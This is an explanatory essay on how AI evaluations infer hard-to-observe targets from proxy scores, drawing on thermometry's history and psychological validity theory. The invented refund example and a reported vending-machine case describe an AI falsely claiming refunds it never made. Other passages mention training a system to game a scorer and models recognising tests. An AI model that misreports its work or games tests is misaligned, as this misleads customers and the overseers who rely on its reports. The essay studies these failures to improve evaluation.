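# Proxy measurement in AI evaluation: how well scores track what we care about

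## What is a proxy, and how are the outputs of AI systems scored?

Proxy measurement means inferring something hard to observe from something easier to observe, as people infer heat from a thermometer. People who evaluate AI systems nearly always do this. They want to know whether a chatbot helps its users, or whether a model reasons well or is safe to release, but they can seldom observe these things directly. So they collect some of the system's outputs, score a feature that a program or a person can check quickly, and use the scores to infer what they want to know.

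The *target* is what the evaluator wants to know about a system. The *proxy* is the observable quantity from which the evaluator infers it. A measure is a proxy only in relation to a target. For example, a politeness score may measure politeness well, but it becomes a proxy (probably a poor one) when someone uses it to judge whether a support assistant solves customers' problems.

Some targets are merely inconvenient to observe. Anyone with access to a customer's bank account, for example, could check whether the customer received a refund. But no record would settle how much reasoning or bias a system has. A target like this is a *construct*. It has to be defined before anyone can measure it, and people may disagree about the definition. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of text that demeans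 social groups. An evaluator has to choose which groups to consider and what counts as demeaning, then tie the definition to something countable, such as passages that equate a group with an animal or a disease. The number of such passages is the proxy. Someone who thinks the list of patterns should also cover common slurs disagrees with the definition, so more accurate counting would not resolve their objection.

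### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with tasks, such as answering questions, repairing programs or serving customers. The system being tested produces an output for each task, and a procedure called a *scorer* turns each output into a score. The evaluator then averages the scores and bases a claim on that average. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can run the same test on different systems.

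*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses GSM8K to illustrate the chain. The target is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The tasks are grade-school word problems with short answers, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored one. A high score shows that the model's answers to many of these problems matched the stored ones. The claim that the model is good at multi-step reasoning needs separate support.

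Every average score summarizes a table of results. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a table with one row for each system, one column for each task, and a record in each cell of how that system did on that task. The table for *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools as well as writing text), has 27 rows and 220 columns, or 5,940 cells. A published ranking reduces each row to a single number.

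Outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators often give a system several attempts at a task. They can combine the results into a score in more than one way, and the choice changes what the score means. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts its chance of succeeding three times in a row at about 42%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. The 98% matters to a programmer who can throw away the failures, and the 42% matters to a company whose customers each expect the agent to work every time.

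*Reliability* and *validity* are terms from educational and psychological testing for the quality of a measurement. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever steps on it. Its readings are perfectly reliable but useless as measurements of weight.

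The two properties fail because of different kinds of error. Random error scatters scores with no pattern, and averaging over more tasks or attempts shrinks it. Systematic error pushes scores consistently up or down for reasons unrelated to the target, and averaging does not reduce it. Adding another thousand tasks to a test with a systematic error makes the result more precise but leaves the error in place. Theories of validity differ, but all that matters for now is that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, because the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and bad evidence for another.

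Terminology in the field is not settled. Anthropic calls a scorer a "grader" in its guide, while Bean and colleagues call it a "metric" in their review. In January 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, released draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, said that consistent practices for supporting the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

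### Four families of scorer

The oldest and simplest scorers are keyword and exact-match checks. A program tests whether the output contains a given word, or whether the final answer is identical to a stored one. These checks take few resources to run and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject correct answers over harmless variation. Truong and Koyejo mention a grading bug in which "$7.00" failed to match "7".

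Sentiment and toxicity classifiers are programs that sort text by tone. Developers typically train them on examples that people have labelled. Given new text, a classifier returns a category or a number, such as how positive the text is or how likely a reader is to find it offensive. Developers can easily run these classifiers on any output because they don't require a stored answer.

Similarity measures compare the output with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. The best-known is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts, roughly, how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. It is still used; *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), a benchmark built on results from published papers, lists BLEU among the metrics it collects. Other similarity measures compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words, so a paraphrase can score well.

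An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that an evaluator prompts to grade an output or to choose the better of two. The prompt often includes a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer must do. Evaluators use LLM judges mainly because the judges can grade essays, conversations and other outputs that have no single right answer.

In Bean and colleagues' review of conference papers from 2018 to 2024, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Those figures probably understate how widely LLM judges are used now. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes automated evaluation as grading often done by an LLM. Many evaluators also combine scoring methods. SQBench, for example, uses automated checks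 for whatever a program can verify and a judge with fixed rubrics for the quality of the rest, then combines the results using preset weights.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) includes other methods besides these four, such as calculating scores from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers, and execution-based scoring, in which the evaluator runs the output and checks the result. Execution is the usual method for code. A repair passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks. Execution is often closer to the target than any check on wording, but it only works when the output can be run.

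Convenience affects what evaluators study. According to guidance from NAAIMES, a decision to automate scoring creates pressure towards constructs that a machine can easily score, and so can favour the proxy over what evaluators want to measure. For example, an evaluator who sets out to study helpfulness but has a sentiment classifier available may end up studying cheerfulness without intending to.

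### An invented example: the refund that never went out

In this invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support assistant to refund $40 for a broken kettle. The assistant is an AI agent with access to the shop's payment system. It answers, "I'm so sorry about the trouble, and thank you for your patience. I have refunded the $40 to your card." But the assistant never issued the refund. The evaluator's target is whether the customer's problem is solved, which here means whether the customer gets the $40.

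If the evaluator uses a keyword check that passes any reply containing the word "refunded", the reply passes. The check tests only whether that string of letters is present.

A sentiment classifier would probably rate the reply as positive, since it contains an apology, thanks and good news, and a toxicity classifier would not flag it as offensive. Both would be right about the tone, but they measure only tone, so a false reply can still score well.

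For the similarity measure, suppose that a member of staff has written this reference answer: "I'm sorry about the trouble. I have refunded the $40 to your card." The simplest overlap score is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, using each reference word at most once. The reply has 20 words and 13 of them match, so it scores 65%. (BLEU is based on the same idea, but also counts longer phrases and penalises outputs that are too short.) Suppose a more honest assistant also fails to send the money, but says so: "I'm sorry, the refund failed and no money has gone out yet." Only 3 of its 12 words match, so it scores 25%. Neither customer has the $40, but the one who got the honest reply at least knows to ask again. The false reply still scores more than twice as high, because the score measures similarity to an answer that would have been true if someone had sent the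 money.

An LLM judge can take account of what a reply means, but it can still pass a reply that falsely claims success. Suppose an evaluator gives the judge only the conversation and a rubric that asks whether the assistant was polite and whether it resolved the request. The user asks for a refund, and the assistant says the refund has been made when it hasn't. Nothing in the conversation contradicts the assistant, so the judge may well pass the reply on both counts. A careful human grader with only the same transcript could make the same mistake, while a judge that also had the log of the assistant's actions might detect that it contained no payment. The problem is therefore less the judge's skill than the evidence the evaluator supplied.

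All four scorers might return the same verdict every time they were run. They would then be highly reliable but, at least in this case, have no validity as measures of solved problems.

According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, an older version of Anthropic's model Claude promised refunds that it never processed while running a real vending machine in the company's office. Anthropic's guide to testing agents distinguishes what an agent says at the end of a task from the outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund request combines a rubric on empathy and clear explanation with a check that the shop's records show the refund as processed. *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of LLM judges on customer-service conversations, also treats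 friendliness, clarity of communication and task resolution as separate criteria, so a friendly conversation that leaves the task unresolved need not count as a success.

Checking the records is a large improvement and would have caught the invented assistant at once. It is still a proxy, because a refund can be marked "processed" in the shop's database and then bounce at the customer's bank. But considerably fewer things can go wrong between the observation and the target, which is mostly what evaluators want from a better proxy.

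### Three claims a score may have to support

People use scores to support claims of different strengths, often without saying which claim they mean. Truong and Koyejo argue that a benchmark is valid only for particular claims. It might support "Model A scores higher than Model B on these 500 multiple-choice questions" but not "Model A reasons better than Model B". Even when the target is clear, as with refunds, people may use a score to support any of three claims.

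Anyone who uses a score to decide whether to send a particular reply, or to flag a particular conversation for review, relies on the claim "this output is good." The scorer therefore has to be right in each case. It was wrong about the customer in the kettle example, even though it is right about most others.

*System A is better than system B.* Individual scoring mistakes matter less for this claim, provided they affect both systems about equally. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that each system handles 100 customers who are owed refunds, and that a scorer passes every reply that announces a refund. System A pays 80 customers and system B pays 70. If each also announces 10 refunds that it never sends, the scores are 90 and 80. The scorer has misjudged 20 replies but still ranks the systems correctly. But if A makes 5 false announcements and B makes 25, the scores are 85 and 95,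 and the scorer ranks the worse system higher even though it is right about 170 of the 200 replies. A scorer's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that its rankings are correct. A small difference between scores may also be due to chance, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Raising the score will raise the target.* Developers rely on this claim whenever they choose changes to a system by their effect on a benchmark, or train a system to score well. The claim is about the effects of changing a system, so it can be false even if a scorer ranks today's systems perfectly. System B's developers could repair its connection to the payment system, which would raise both the number of customers who get their money and the score. Or they could train B to announce a refund in every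 reply, which would raise the score to 100 while the number of customers paid stayed at 70.

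## How did thermometers come to be trusted, and does the comparison with AI evaluation hold?

An evaluator who doubts a score for a construct such as reasoning has no independent record to check it against. For a long time, the same was true of temperature. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, but they needed a thermometer to measure the difference in numbers, and they seemed to need those numbers already to check the thermometer.

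*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how scientists dealt with this problem, which Chang calls the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). A set of NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, divides the problem into four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from an observable quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that connects the two, X = *f*(Y). But to test whether they have the right *f*, they would have to know X as well as Y, and they can't observe X directly.

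Every proxy depends on some *f*, though evaluators rarely write it down. Evaluators who treat a rise from 40% to 60% on a benchmark as the same improvement as a rise from 60% to 80% assume that *f* is a straight line.

### Finding points that stay fixed

Early investigators first judged heat by touch. They accepted the movement of a fluid in a tube as a sign of heat because it mostly agreed with what they felt, and they could soon use the tube to correct their feelings. For example, someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bowl, feels two temperatures at once, but a thermometer in the bowl gives one reading. According to the NYU notes, Chang calls this relation between old and new standards the "principle of respect". A new standard must agree with the old one well enough to count as a measure of the same thing, but it can correct the old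 one in particular cases.

To turn the height of a thermometer's liquid into a number, instrument makers needed *fixed points*, events or places that are always at the same temperature. In *Evolution of temperature measurement*, Machin (2024) mentions some odd ones they tried, including melting butter and a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory. He also describes a thermometer from 1754 with eighteen scales, which let its user convert between them.

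Boiling water is a less reliable reference point than it seems, because its boiling point changes with air pressure, the vessel and the amount of air dissolved in the water. In 1812 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before boiling explosively, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

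Scientists made the fixed point reliable by specifying how to produce it, with the thermometer in the steam above the boiling water at a standard pressure. The steam's temperature was steady partly by luck. In the 1880s John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature if it contains no dust, and the apparatus had dust in it only because nobody had thought to filter the air.

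### Agreement at two points

Suppose a maker has two good fixed points. The maker marks 0 on the tube where the liquid stands in melting ice, marks 100 where it stands in steam, and divides the distance into a hundred equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids then give these readings, which the NYU notes take from Chang:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
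| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrated them to match at those points. In between, the water thermometer reads 5 when the mercury one reads 25. Yet the correlation between the water and mercury readings is about 0.96, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

The mercury readings average 50 and the water readings average 37.6. Multiplying each mercury reading's distance from its average by the matching water reading's distance from its average gives five products that add up to 6,300. The squared distances add up to 6,250 for mercury and about 6,881 for water, and the square root of 6,250 × 6,881 is about 6,558. The correlation is 6,300 divided by 6,558, or 0.96.

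So a correlation that is very high by most evaluators' standards goes with a 20-degree disagreement. At these five points, the water thermometer can show which of two baths is hotter, but not whether a bath is halfway to boiling. Near the bottom of the scale, it can also give the same reading at two different temperatures, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4°C and then expands. This fault is worse, and the five points are too widely spaced to reveal it.

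The table doesn't show that mercury is the correct one, either. Mercury's steps look even only because the table uses mercury as the standard.

### De Luc's mixtures and Dalton's objection

De Luc tried to produce a known temperature without relying on a thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel. The mixture should end up halfway between the two, at 40 on De Luc's scale of 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc also tried other proportions, and mercury was never off by more than 1.4 degrees in the mixtures listed in the NYU notes. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

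This experiment is clever, but it assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature (in modern terms, that water has a constant *specific heat*). If cold water needed more heat per degree than hot water, the cold half of the mixture would warm by less than 40 degrees and the hot half would cool by more. The mixture would then settle below 40, and mercury's reading of 38.6 might be exactly right.

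In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton objected that there was little use in mixing hot and cold water to find the true midpoint until someone had settled whether specific heat was constant. His own theory implied that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy, in France, had argued in 1803 that they were cooler. Both men thought of heat as a fluid, called caloric, but they disagreed about how matter held it. Measuring water's specific heat at different temperatures might have decided between them, but that would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

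### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault held thermometers to a weaker standard than accuracy. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Regnault called this *comparability*, and tested it by changing features of the thermometers that should not affect their readings.

Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test because those made from different kinds of glass disagreed. They all read 100 in steam, of course, but when an air thermometer read 250, a mercury thermometer of fine crystal read 253.0 and one of ordinary glass read 250.05. At 350 on the air thermometer, they read 360.5 and 354.0. Glass expands too, so a mercury thermometer's reading depends partly on its glass. The two instruments could not both be right, because a thing has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this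 assumption the principle of single value and argues that neither logic nor experience can prove it, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure anything without it.

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled them with air at different densities and heated them to about 340°C, and their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. From then on he used only air thermometers above 100°C.

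Comparability is a harder test than reliability, in the sense of getting the same answer twice. The crystal thermometer might have read 360.5 every time, and only a second thermometer in different glass could reveal the fault. But a set of identical water thermometers would also pass the test, however inaccurate they were. Regnault's result therefore depends on which things he thought to vary, and one further variation did matter. A thermometer that contained a sulphurous gas differed from the air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees at around 320°C. If several types had each passed the test and disagreed with one another, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. According to Granados Mateo, Regnault showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals but did not prove that they were correct.

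### Why should agreement count as evidence?

Chang argues that scientists never find an unquestionable starting point and don't need one. They start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. The results are justified by *coherence*, meaning how well the measurements and beliefs support one another.

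The history of measuring very high temperatures supports this view. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. His conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F. Other methods, such as timing how long hot metal took to cool, gave values between about 1,600 and 3,500°F. According to the NYU notes, Chang holds that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. But they agreed far better with one another than with the clay, and scientists abandoned the clay. The modern value is between 2,100 and 2,190°F.

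Chang does not describe this kind of progress as getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a measurement with the truth directly. A more realist answer is that different instruments agree because one property affects all of them. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C with an electrical thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. An electric current and the expansion of alcohol have so little in common that this agreement would be a strange coincidence if no single property affected both.

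Philosophers call this a *common cause* argument. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, associates it with Wesley Salmon and defends a related but more cautious argument. Isaac argues that when methods with different theoretical assumptions produce the same precise number, something in the world must be stable at that point, even if scientists' description of it turns out to be wrong.

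The two answers differ on which agreements to value. If only coherence matters, any agreeing measurement seems to help. If the point is to detect a common cause, agreement counts only to the extent that the instruments could have disagreed, so ten mercury thermometers in the same glass provide almost no more evidence than one. The common-cause view is more useful to an evaluator because it justifies discounting agreement between instruments that were unlikely to disagree.

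Agreement between instruments is limited as evidence, because two distinct properties can rise together over the whole observed range and separate outside it. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to have bigger vocabularies, because both grow with age. A researcher who had studied only primary schools might take shoe size for a measure of language ability, but it would be a poor predictor of vocabulary in adults. Agreement is therefore strongest as evidence when it holds across very different designs and over a wide range.

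### What carries over to AI

Evaluators calibrate in a circle, as thermometer makers did. They check an automatic scorer against human ratings, then sometimes use the scorer to find ratings that people got wrong. If Chang is right, this circularity is acceptable, provided that evaluators actually use each to correct the other.

Regnault's test can be applied to AI evaluation with little change. An evaluator can reword the questions, reorder the answer options or swap one LLM judge for another, and see whether the scores change. If they do, the scores partly measure the wording, the order or the judge. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because LLM judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people.

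Fixed points have a close counterpart in attempts to put many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them to the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores about 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and about 88% when it is two units above.

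Only the gap between C and D affects the score, so adding 10 to every C and D would change nothing, and neither would doubling them all and halving every α. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, the same problem thermometer makers had before they agreed on ice and steam as fixed points. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach to compute its Epoch Capabilities Index, but fixes the scale with two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These are weaker fixed points than ice and steam, because any laboratory can check a thermometer against melting ice, while a model's index value depends on all the results Epoch has collected and can shift when Epoch adds new ones.

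Extending a scale into a new range also works, and fails, in much the same way for benchmarks as for thermometers. Johann Gmelin recorded temperatures as low as −120°F in Siberia in the 1730s and 1740s. The mercury in his thermometer had frozen, which happens at about −40°F, so readings below that point were meaningless. Benchmarks have a working range too. Two very weak models can both score 0% on a hard mathematics test even if one is much better, and two strong models can both get nearly everything right on an easy one.

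The remedy is to connect scales where they overlap. Wedgwood used the expansion of silver to connect the top of the mercury scale with the bottom of the clay scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates quality-adjusted changes in the price of AI services, uses ten "anchor" benchmarks to connect an earlier era of models with a later one, and tests whether the connection drifts. Thin overlap is risky, as Wedgwood found, because an error in the connecting piece shifts everything beyond it. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs in Ho and colleagues' data have a score. They suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models in the data do well on them.

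They also made a comparison similar to Pouillet's. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Their capability numbers accounted for about 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). That is encouraging, but both measures are based on models' success rates on sets of tasks, so they are much less independent than alcohol and electrical thermometers.

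### Where the comparison fails

When two objects touch, the hotter one cools and the colder one warms until their temperatures match. This process determines which was hotter, regardless of which thermometer is used. No comparable process determines which of two AI systems is more capable. Suppose system A scores 90 on coding and 60 on translation, and system B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If coding counts for 60% and translation for 40%, A wins by 78 to 76. The ranking depends on how much someone cares about each task, and more accurate measurement would not change that.

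The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that scores on 14 benchmarks tended to rise and fall together across 39 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension closely approximates the scores on 39 benchmarks. These findings make a single capability number look reasonable. But Epoch's analysis of benchmark correlations gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the readings, and both figures are well below the correlation of 1 between the good mercury thermometer and the bad water thermometer in the table.

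The disagreements are partly systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability numbers predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. This is why Epoch calls what remains after it removes the main dimension "Claudiness". Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three underlying factors in language models' scores with another from the same year that found one. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture capability, and that they used one for simplicity. Their number seems a fair summary of the models and benchmarks that went into it, but a poor guide to how a particular model will do on a kind of task that none of those benchmarks covers.

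Thermometry also gained a basis in physical law in the 1850s, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with James Joule on a theory that defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. Since 2019 the definition of the kelvin has rested on a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, argues that only statistical mechanics, the theory of heat as the motion of particles, gives strong grounds for saying how much hotter one thing is than another. Before statistical mechanics, scientists had good reason to believe that temperatures could be ordered, but only weak reason to believe that the differences between them had definite sizes.

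AI evaluation is still at that earlier stage. The S-shaped curve in the equation corresponds to *f*, and Ho and colleagues chose it because it was simple and roughly fitted the way scores tend to rise. Stretching one part of the capability scale and squeezing another would change the gaps between models but not their ranking. Epoch says that, in theory, a ten-point rise on its index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that modelling assumptions determine those intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection seems right, but less damaging than the title suggests. Regnault's air thermometers were useful before anyone had the theory to justify them. Without a law, evaluators can still rank systems, but they should be wary of claims that progress has doubled in speed,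 because such claims depend on the sizes of the gaps.

The last difference is that AI systems can be prepared for a test and can change between tests. A cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures, but a physicist can calculate the effect and correct for it. AI developers, however, prepare their models for benchmarks, and Epoch warns that its index may overestimate some models for this reason, with some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do it more aggressively. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Even without these problems, AI systems change as developers update them. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the usual notion of reliability assumes that the object stays the same. If an AI service scores 70 in March and 75 in June, an outsider may be unable to tell whether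 the test is noisy or the system has changed.

### Proposals for a measurement theory of AI

Perrier wants AI research to have its own formal theory of measurement. Researchers would start with an observable relation, such as "system A is at least as capable as system B on these tasks", and check that it is consistent. For instance, if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Only then would they assign numbers, whose meaning would depend on which checks the relation had passed. A leaderboard usually supports only a ranking, while a scale like Celsius also lets us compare differences. Energy use has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one system uses twice as much as another. Perrier accepts that the checks may fail, because systems good at different things may have no single order, and that capability may then need several scales. The proposal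 is an outline without measurements, but following it would already rule out some common uses of leaderboards.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) take the thermometer comparison more literally in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. Citing Chang, they argue that people could build capability scales from human performance, just as they built temperature scales from familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water. A question's difficulty level is L = −log*_B_*(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. There are 18 such scales, for different kinds of ability and knowledge, so the approach does not treat capability as a single quantity.

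*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues start from the results of people who took the tests and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. Their scale for measuring language models therefore depends on a language model's guesses. Regnault did something similar when he used mercury thermometers inside the air apparatus after showing that mercury was unreliable. He could do this safely because the mercury measured only a small amount of air, at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers gave nearly the same readings. Romero and colleagues can check their estimates against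 real results for some groups of test-takers, and they report low errors for the best version of their method, but they have no results to check against for most of the world's population.

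## What shows that a test measures the concept it is named after?

Psychologists have faced a harder version of the thermometer makers' problem for about a century. They want to measure anxiety or intelligence, but they have nothing like melting ice to fix a point on the scale, and no physical law to define the scale. Since the 1950s they have produced several conflicting accounts of what justifies calling a questionnaire a test of anxiety, and people who evaluate AI systems have borrowed from these accounts.

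An air force can easily check a test for trainee pilots by comparing the scores with a *criterion*, an outcome it already accepts as what it wants, such as how well the trainees later fly. Similarly, an evaluator can compare a support assistant's replies with the shop's payment records. Tests of anxiety or reasoning can't be checked this way because neither concept has such a criterion.

### Five accounts of validity

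In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking a test against a theory of the construct it is meant to measure. The theory links the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they called this set of links a *nomological network*. A theory might hold, for example, that anxiety rises before surgery, falls after a sedative and makes complicated tasks harder to learn. If scores on an anxiety questionnaire follow the same pattern, the questionnaire and the theory both gain support. If the scores stay level after the sedative, the problem could be the questionnaire, the theory or the dose.

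A simple network for mathematical reasoning might include two predictions. A model's accuracy should stay the same when only the names in a word problem change, and it should not depend on how often particular numbers occur in the training data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, mentions studies in which changing the names shifted scores drastically. Wallach and colleagues cite one in which scores correlated with the frequency of numbers in the training data. So either the tests partly measure familiarity, or the models are not reasoning as the theory defines it.

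Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in 1959. Two tests of the same trait should agree even if they use different methods (*convergent validity*), and tests of different traits should agree less (*discriminant validity*). Convergence alone is weak evidence, because someone who tends to tick "yes" will score high on any two questionnaires that give points for "yes". Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to set out all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

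Suppose evaluators test many models for reasoning and for refusal of harmful requests. They test each concept twice, once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers that an LLM judge grades. Here are invented average correlations for two possible outcomes:

| Pair of tests | Scores follow the concept | Scores follow the format |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different formats | 0.70 | 0.20 |
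| Different concepts, same format | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Different concepts, different formats | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the right-hand column, a multiple-choice test of reasoning correlates more strongly with a multiple-choice test of refusal than with the other test of reasoning. Someone who had run only the two multiple-choice tests might have mistaken the 0.65 correlation for evidence that reasoning and refusal are related.

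Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, worried that having many separate types of validity let a test's publisher choose whichever was easiest to show. In the 1980s, he argued that they are all evidence for a single judgment about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from the scores and the actions they take. A test can fail by leaving out part of the concept, as a reasoning benchmark does if it contains only arithmetic. It can also fail by also measuring something else, such as skill at following a required answer format. More controversially, Messick held that the consequences of using a test bear on its validity.

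Michael Kane's account, developed from the 1990s onwards, is probably the most practical. People who use a score write down the argument that leads from it to their decision, then test the weakest steps. For GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, the argument might have four steps: an answer that matches the stored one is right (scoring); the model would do about as well on other problems of this kind (generalisation); a model that solves such problems can also reason in several steps elsewhere (extrapolation); so a company can let it check invoices (decision). Each step needs its own evidence, and even excellent scoring doesn't show that the extrapolation holds.

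Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations cannot establish that. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, not because vocabulary affects shoe size.

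### Where the accounts conflict

Messick and Kane treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, and the NCME definition follows them. Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a property of the test itself, so a valid test stays valid even if someone draws an unjustified conclusion from it. The two views differ most clearly on whether the consequences of using a measure affect its validity. Wallach and colleagues imagine a company that measures demeaning text in order to suppress it, and so censors replies to disabled people who ask for advice on writing about their own lives. Messick would count this harm in judging the measure's validity, while on Borsboom and colleagues' causal view the harm is an objection to the company, and the measure may still be accurate. The dispute seems to be mostly about whether to count the harm against the measure or the company, since both sides can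 accept that it matters.

If a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws, people who believe in different laws seem to be measuring different things. Yet Dalton and Haüy wrongly thought that heat was a fluid, and the thermometers of their day still measured temperature, because temperature moved the mercury. This is a good argument for the causal view, which holds that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. But this view gives an evaluator little to do while nobody knows whether the attribute exists. No one has identified a single property inside language models that differs from model to model and produces their answers to reasoning questions. A strict reading of Borsboom and colleagues therefore leaves open whether any benchmark measures reasoning.

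In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) uses this difficulty to argue for Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. A network defines "reasoning" by its stated relations to other capabilities, without assuming that reasoning is a real thing inside the model. Freiesleben argues that researchers who want to keep attributing reasoning or theory of mind to language models should accept the standard of evidence that goes with those terms.

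The drawback is that a network requires definite predictions, and AI researchers have few about how one capability should affect another. They could borrow predictions from theories of human cognition, but Kearns warns that this misrepresents language models, because they are a different kind of system from humans. For example, a model's arithmetic can improve predictably with its number of parameters, a relationship with no human counterpart. Freiesleben's proposal is therefore a reasonable standard, but few capability claims could meet it at present.

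### Taking "bias" through four levels

Computer scientists took up these ideas rather late. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues objected to treating scores on a few popular datasets as progress towards general ability. Each dataset comes from particular sources and serves particular purposes, so it cannot represent everything a system might do. In *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Branford and Kraft quote Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as data and a metric "conceptualized as representing" certain tasks or abilities. The wording is apt because it leaves open whether the benchmark actually represents them.

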